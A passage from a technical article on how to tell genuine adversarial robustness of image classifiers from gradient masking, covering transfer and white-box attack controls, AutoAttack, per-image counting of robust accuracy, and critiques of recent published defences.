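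Even if transfer had failed completely, the inference would be weak. Transfer attacks also fail while white-box attacks succeed on PubDef, whose gradient is sound, but the same pattern can occur when the gradient is partly masked. It occurred on Papernot's MNIST network trained on perturbations of 0.3, although most of the similar networks that Tramèr's team trained had masked gradients. In EMS-YOLO's case, the surrogates may have used different features. The white-box attack's success is better evidence, because PGD couldn't have reduced mAP by 92% using a completely useless gradient.

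Partial masking is still possible, and the white-box results contain a possible sign of it. Ten-step PGD removed fewer detections as the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, even though the larger budget also allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The loss includes detections too faint to be counted, so it needn't match the number of detections removed exactly. Still, APGD with 100 steps removed 89.0% of detections at the larger budget, which suggests that ten-step PGD had optimized its loss poorly. One possible reason is that PGD's step size grew with the budget, and the smooth replacement for the firing function may be less accurate over longer steps.

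Kang and Baek give two other reasons to trust the gradient. Attacks with more steps removed more detections, and an attack that also disturbed the membrane potentials had a small extra effect on EMS-YOLO but none on three other spiking detectors. These results show that the gradient carries some information, but not that it leads to the worst perturbation within the budget, because both attacks follow the same kind of gradient. A query attack would provide an independent check, but they left query attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

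## Which controls separate real robustness from a failed attack?

When an attack fails, either the target is robust on those images or something went wrong with the attack. Evaluators can tell which by running the same attack where they already know the right result. For example, it should break an undefended network, and with an unlimited budget it should break any network. It makes sense to start with quick checks for faults in the set-up, because those faults can produce the same numbers as gradient masking.

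### Put both attacks on the same footing

The white-box attack and the transfer attack need the same images, norm, ε and range of pixel values. It is easy to get this wrong in code because many networks rescale pixels before classifying them, for instance by subtracting the average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the white-box code applies an ε of 8/255 to the rescaled pixels and the transfer code applies it to the original ones, the white-box attack's ε is only 2/255 on the original scale. The transfer attack may then win for that reason alone. After each attack, the evaluator should clip every pixel to the valid range, measure the distance from the original image, and run the result through the complete defence.

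Only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack should count towards the attack's success. Suppose a target misclassifies 10 of 100 images without an attack and 25 under a transfer attack. The attack succeeded on at least 15 of the 90 images that the target originally classified correctly, or about 17%. Finding the exact number requires the results for each image, because a perturbation sometimes corrects a mistake.

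The attack's perturbation budget must also match the one in the designers' robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues point out that if the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 may be informative but doesn't refute the claim.

### Check that the transferred perturbations work somewhere

A failed transfer attack is informative only if it could have succeeded. The evaluator should first confirm that the perturbations fool the surrogate, then test them on an undefended network that has the target's architecture and was not used to make them. If they fool this network on 85% of images and the target on 10%, the defence has changed something that affects the attack. If they fool the undefended network on only 12% and the target on 10%, the attack is weak and its failure is almost no evidence about the defence.

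Random noise shows how many errors come from the size of the perturbation alone. The evaluator shifts each pixel up or down by ε at random and counts the errors. If noise causes nearly as many errors as the transferred perturbations, the transfer errors aren't evidence that the surrogate's gradient provides a useful direction.

Random noise can also serve as an attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. If any of them fools the target on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example. If none does, that is only weak evidence of robustness. After 10,000 failed draws, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of random perturbations fool the target, but a gradient attack can find much rarer ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example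 of a system that fails once in a billion trials, which a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of exposing.

Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and adversarial examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. But a surrogate with the same defence can have the same masked gradient, and an undefended one may rely on different features from the target. An evaluator should therefore use at least one undefended surrogate and one adversarially trained surrogate, plus a copy of the target without the suspect component if that component can be removed. An image counts as broken if a perturbation from any of these surrogates makes the target misclassify it.

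### Run the white-box attack until it stops improving

A white-box attack can do worse than a transfer attack simply because it stopped too early. With ε = 8/255, ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 can't move a pixel more than 5/255 from its starting value, while a transferred FGSM perturbation uses the full 8/255. Steps can also be too large. With a step size of 16/255, almost every step moves each pixel to one edge of its allowed range or the other, so the attack rarely tests values in between.

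Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and trying several step sizes. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. Restarting from different random points helps when the loss surface traps some runs but not others. If the transfer attack no longer beats the white-box attack after these changes, poor settings probably caused the reversal.

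The attack should also save every image it visits that fools the target, or at least the best one. PGD may reach a misclassified image at step 30 and return to a correctly classified one by step 100. If the program checks only the last image, it reports a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor and colleagues (2022), calls this "silent success".

The evaluator then changes the loss, because cross-entropy, a targeted loss and the difference between logits can have very different gradients at the same image, as they did for distilled networks. Adding a nearly identical attack doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the basic iterative method, which differ mainly in PGD's random start.

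The next control runs the attack at a range of perturbation budgets ε, from zero up to a size at which no classifier could be right. The success rate should keep rising until it reaches 100%. If it levels off below that, the attack is failing, as it did on the saturated ballot classifier. The step size or the number of steps has to grow with ε, or the attack may never reach the larger perturbations that the budget allows.

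A 100% success rate at the largest budget in a sweep doesn't prove that the attack works at small budgets. The loss gradient can be misleading near the original image but informative further away, and PGD can reach the informative region only if the budget is large enough.

An attack on a defence with a random or non-differentiable step needs EOT or BPDA, and each has a simple control. For a random defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices to one value. The attack should then succeed, and if it still fails, randomness isn't the only obstacle. For a non-differentiable component, they suggest putting it in front of an undefended network and attacking that. If the attack fails there too, the component alone is enough to stop it.

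A randomised defence can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose the defence misclassifies an unperturbed image 2% of the time. In 100 trials, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The evaluator should classify both the original and the perturbed image many times and compare the error rates, instead of counting a single error as a success.

The next control is to run at least two query attacks, one that uses scores and one that uses only labels. If the gradient attack is working, they should do worse than it on almost every image, not only on average. Carlini and colleagues call it strong evidence of gradient masking when query attacks do better. They also warn that the query attacks available in 2019 generally did badly on randomised models, so a failed query attack is not evidence that such a model is robust.

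These attacks are all standard, and a new defence may stop them for a reason their inventors never considered. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tailors its attacks to each defence. The researchers read the defence's paper and code to find a possible weakness, built a loss that gradient descent could follow to adversarial examples, chose a way to minimise it, and used each failure to revise the loss. They broke all thirteen defences they studied, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. A failed adaptive attack by a defence's designers is therefore weak evidence of robustness if they stopped after one or two ideas.

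Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for some networks a formal proof of the kind Wong and colleagues used can give a lower bound. If attacks leave 62% accuracy and a proof covers 40% of the images, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 62%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but note that they often take too much computation for large networks and cover only the images tested.

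### AutoAttack

AutoAttack automates part of this procedure. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each target:

| Attack | How it searches | Problem it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy, with shorter steps when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
| APGD-DLR | The same search on a ratio of logit differences | A saturated softmax |
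| FAB | Gradient steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary | A loss that leads away from the boundary |
| Square | Random changes to square patches, judged by the target's scores | A useless gradient |

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. For an image of class y, the untargeted loss is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 220, 0 and −20, with the true class first, the loss is −220/240, or about −0.92. Dividing all three logits by 100 gives the same value, so a network can't weaken this attack just by making its logits larger.

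An image counts as robust only if the target model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than earlier evaluations had for all but one. The difference was often more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is less reliable against some defences. Its standard version is designed for classifiers that always give the same output for the same image. A randomised defence adds noise to the gradients used by the first three attacks and to the scores compared by Square, the fourth, so the evaluator needs a version that averages over random draws. AutoAttack also can't repair a broken gradient, which may be missing or wrong if a defence adjusts itself to each image. Square works without a gradient, but it is weaker and can't always make up for the failure of the other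 three.

AutoAttack doesn't include a transfer attack either, so a low success rate doesn't rule out that an attack transferred from a surrogate would have done better. Because it is a fixed set of attacks, it can also miss weaknesses that a newer attack finds. Talluri's review mentions a newer attack from Guo and colleagues that treats the terms of the loss separately, so that one term's gradient can't dominate the others. It did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

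### Count the results image by image

Average success rates hide how much two attacks overlap. Suppose a target classifies 1,000 images correctly. The white-box attack breaks 200 of them, the transfer attack breaks 300, and 120 images are in both groups:

| | Transfer succeeds | Transfer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box succeeds | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| White-box fails | 180 | 620 | 800 |
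| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Together the attacks break 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 images, so the measured robust accuracy on these images is 62%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack alone and 70% under the transfer attack alone. If the test set also contained 100 images that the target misclassified without an attack, robust accuracy over the whole set would be 620/1,100, or about 56%.

Carlini and colleagues include this way of counting in their checklist. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the target is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. For N images, the figure to report is

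robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

The minimum over attacks has to be taken for each image before averaging across images. Averaging first and then choosing the best attack gives 70% in this example, which counts the target as robust on 80 images that the white-box attack broke.

The 180 images in the lower left of the table matter most for detecting masking. For each one, the transfer attack found an adversarial example within the budget and the white-box attack did not. The white-box attack succeeded on only 120 (40%) of the 300 images that the transfer attack proved vulnerable.

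We can also use that 40% to estimate roughly how many vulnerable images both attacks missed. If the white-box attack finds 40% of all vulnerable images, its 200 successes suggest that there are 200/0.4 = 500, and that the true robust accuracy is about 50%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The estimate assumes that success with one attack doesn't make success with the other more likely. In practice, images close to the decision boundary are easy for both attacks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of vulnerable images too low. The estimate is a reason to keep looking for vulnerable images, but 62% remains the figure to report.

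Comparing the attacks image by image can expose masking even when the white-box attack breaks more images in total. Suppose the target's gradient is zero on 400 of the 1,000 images and useful on the other 600. The white-box attack breaks 500 of the 600 and none of the 400. A weak transfer attack breaks 100 of the 400 and 50 of the 600, and the white-box attack also broke all 50 of those. The white-box attack has the higher total, 500 to 150, but it missed 100 of the 150 images that the transfer attack broke. If an image counts as robust only when neither attack breaks it, robust accuracy is 40% instead of the 50% measured with the white-box attack alone.

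A white-box attack normally fails on a few images where a transfer attack succeeds, since no attack finds every adversarial example. To judge whether the number is unusual, the evaluator can run the same two attacks on a conventional adversarially trained network and compare the share of the transfer attack's successes that the white-box attack misses.

### What each outcome can mean

The same result can have several causes, so the next control should be one on which those causes predict different results:

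| Outcome | Possible causes | Next control |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer breaks more images than the white-box attack | Masking, too few steps, a bad step size, unequal budgets or a bug | Check the budgets, double the steps, and run the same code on an undefended network |
| White-box breaks more, but misses many transferred successes | Masking on some images, or an attack that hasn't converged | Inspect the gradients on the missed images and change the loss |
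| White-box breaks more and misses almost none | A useful gradient, or a transfer attack too weak to reveal the misses | Test the perturbations on an undefended network and try other surrogates |
| Both fail, but transfer fools an undefended copy | Robustness, or masking combined with different features | Use a robust surrogate, repair the gradient and run a query attack |
| Both fail, and transfer also fails on an undefended copy | A poor surrogate or a bug | Fix the transfer attack before judging the target |
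| FGSM beats PGD on the same target | PGD is stuck, its steps are unsuitable or its code is faulty | Add restarts, vary the step size and save the best image |
| A random direction does as well as the gradient | A useless gradient, or a target that the budget can't affect | Increase the budget and replace the suspect layer's gradient |
| Success stops rising as ε grows | A useless gradient, or steps too small for the budget | Scale the steps with ε and run an unbounded attack |

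When an attack fails, researchers should suspect a bug as much as they suspect the defence. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in applying them. They recommend testing new attack code on defences that other researchers have already broken, and on networks deliberately built to be easy to break. Re-implementing someone else's defence can also introduce mistakes, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to release their code and the exact trained model.

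### How reliable are the published diagnostics?

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An unbounded attack doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

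They warn that the signs may not catch every case. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a range of CIFAR-10 networks, and the results show how often the signs fail. The table gives accuracy for some of these networks at ε = 8/255, unless it states another budget. SPSA is the black-box attack.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | SPSA | AutoAttack |
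|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
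| Feature scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

Feature scattering passes most of the tests. PGD does better than FGSM, the unbounded attack always succeeds, and a larger budget increases the success rate. SPSA beats PGD by only half a percentage point. Yet AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 39.0%, so PGD missed many adversarial examples. The clearest warning is that doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 21.5 for the PGD-trained network. Adversarial interpolation, another training method, shows the same pattern but also fails the unbounded test, because 4% accuracy remains.

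Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates in otherwise ordinary training. A network trained this way also passes the tests in the table if PGD is the white-box attack, although its accuracy is 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. SPSA couldn't reveal the problem because it was much weaker than PGD on this network.

Gomes proposes treating a large gap between a single-step attack and a stronger one as another sign of gradient masking. This sign identifies the FGSM-trained network, which is more accurate under FGSM than without an attack. But the undefended ResNet-18 also has a gap of 43 points, and PGD finds an adversarial example for every image by following that network's gradient. A large gap therefore shows that a single step is unreliable, but isn't enough to show that a defence is hiding anything from an iterative attack.

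Each of these signs is either present or absent, but Gomes wanted to measure the degree of masking. One proposed metric is the average length of the input gradient. Gomes expected it to be larger on masked networks, whose loss often rises sharply near the image and then falls again. Single-step training produces curved loss surfaces like this, but saturation masks the gradient by making it zero, so a masked network can have a very large or very small average gradient length.

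Talluri's automated screening tool would pass a fully saturated network, because it flags a network only if the average gradient length exceeds 0.1, and a saturated network would score zero. Talluri calls this measure FOSC, but it isn't the first-order stationary condition that Li and colleagues used on TRADES. The tool also flagged the fast single-step network by Wong and colleagues, in which Gomes saw no signs of masking. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on 12 configurations already known to be masked, so the figure doesn't come from an independent test.

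Gomes also measures the cosine between single-step and multi-step (PGD) perturbations, as Tramèr and colleagues did on ImageNet. This comparison is useful when PGD works, but if PGD also gets stuck, as it partly did on feature scattering, both directions are poor and may still agree.

Pintor and colleagues examine the attack instead of the network. Their indicators use information the attack produces as it runs, such as whether the gradients are zero and whether the loss is still changing when the attack stops. These indicators can suggest a specific fix. For example, zero gradients are a reason to use a different loss or BPDA, and a loss that is still rising is a reason to run more steps. But an attack can still settle at a poor solution without any obvious fault.

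Zimmermann and colleagues test attacks more directly in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), by checking whether they can find an adversarial example that must exist. For each image, they keep the classifier's internal features but fit a new two-class output layer that puts the original image in one class and a chosen point within the perturbation budget in the other, which makes that point an adversarial example. If an attack can't find it or any other adversarial example, the attack's failure on the real classifier isn't evidence of robustness.

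If an attack fails to find the planted example, the evaluator knows that success was possible, which an ordinary failed attack doesn't show. But passing the test shows only that the attack works on the modified classifier. The new output layer may remove a problem that the original one caused, such as saturation, and the planted example may be easier to find than real ones.

Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019, including adversarial training with PGD, didn't pass them all. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in some earlier evaluation. The list is therefore most useful for finding reasons to distrust a result.

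### The controls on recent defences

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal values. In their three tests for obfuscated gradients, PGD did better with more steps and with larger budgets, and Square did worse than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. These are their accuracies for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. "C&W" is an iterative version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and "combined" counts an image as robust only if it survives FGSM, both versions of PGD they ran, and C&W.

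| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.47 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 points |
| C&W | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 points |
| Combined | 46.05% | 51.04% | 4.99 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 points |

More than two-thirds of the gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. A3 therefore made PGD less effective at finding adversarial examples, even though the network passed all three tests. The remaining 3 points may be real robustness, but the checks didn't include a transfer attack or an attack designed for the module. Square's result adds little evidence, because a query attack can be weaker than a gradient attack even when the gradient attack misses many adversarial examples.

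AutoAttack also gives a misleading result if the evaluator runs it on the wrong network. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposes a defence that puts a randomised set of small learned filters in front of an existing classifier. A ResNet-v2 with these filters kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, compared with 84.66% without an attack. But the attacker in this test knew only the original classifier, not the filters. The result therefore measures transfer from the undefended classifier, and the SODEF test showed that AutoAttack is poorly suited to transfer. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

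Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which should stop a perturbation made for one filter from working on another. An attacker can still average the gradients. If four filters have perpendicular gradients of equal length, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each one. To a first approximation, a step along the average raises the loss through each filter half as much as a step of the same size designed for that filter alone. The defence would then double the perturbation an attacker needs without removing the adversarial examples. The paper also evaluates the defence against BPDA and EOT, the relevant tests for a claim of white-box robustness.

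*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) applied several controls to the same set of defences, which compress and reconstruct each ImageNet photograph before it is classified. Some of the compression models, including JPEG and a neural network called Hyperprior, are designed only to keep the result close to the original. Others, including HiFiC and the high-realism setting of CRDR, also fill in plausible detail so that the result looks like a natural photograph.

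The researchers attacked the full system with PGD, transferred perturbations from the bare classifier, and tried BPDA with two replacements for the compression step. One replacement did nothing to the image, and the other was a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, which they had trained to imitate the compression. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy with ε = 4/255 and ten steps:

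| Compression model | No attack | Transfer from the bare classifier | White-box PGD | BPDA, do-nothing | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

On Hyperprior, white-box PGD has no effect, while transferred perturbations lower accuracy by 30 points. Too few steps did not cause PGD's failure, since accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 steps. Replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector gave an accuracy of 79.22%. At 16/255, the random vector lowered accuracy slightly more than the real gradient did, to 76.58% compared with 77.84%. The gradient was therefore useless to the attack. Almost no robustness remained under U-Net BPDA, which shows how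 much the other attacks had missed.

The same controls give a more favourable but less certain result for CRDR. White-box PGD beats both the transfer attack and BPDA, so there is no reversal. However, ten steps weren't enough:

| PGD steps, ε = 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
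| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Accuracy in the high-realism setting fell by almost half when the attack ran for 400 steps instead of 10, and the advantage over low realism shrank from about 20 points to 11.5. Part of that advantage comes from higher accuracy without an attack, which was 62.02% with high realism and 46.14% with low realism. At 400 steps, the high-realism setting kept 31% of its unattacked accuracy and the low-realism setting kept 17%. More realistic reconstructions still seem to make the attack harder, but by much less than it appeared at 10 steps.

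Räber and colleagues conclude that masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism. They argue partly that CRDR's robustness at small budgets is probably real because PGD reduces its accuracy to nearly zero at large ones. Feature scattering is a counterexample, because unbounded PGD broke it completely while PGD at 8/255 missed many adversarial examples. Räber and colleagues also plotted the loss around attacked images and found it about equally rough at low and high realism, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 for the bare classifier. This suggests that realism doesn't add to the masking, but both settings may still have some. At 16/255, U-Net BPDA sometimes beat white-box PGD on CRDR. A U-Net attack run for hundreds of steps would be a better test of CRDR's robustness.

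The plots follow a method from Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' 2025 re-evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The re-evaluation used EOT among other techniques, and Räber and colleagues cite it as an example of adaptive attacks breaking a defence that had looked robust.
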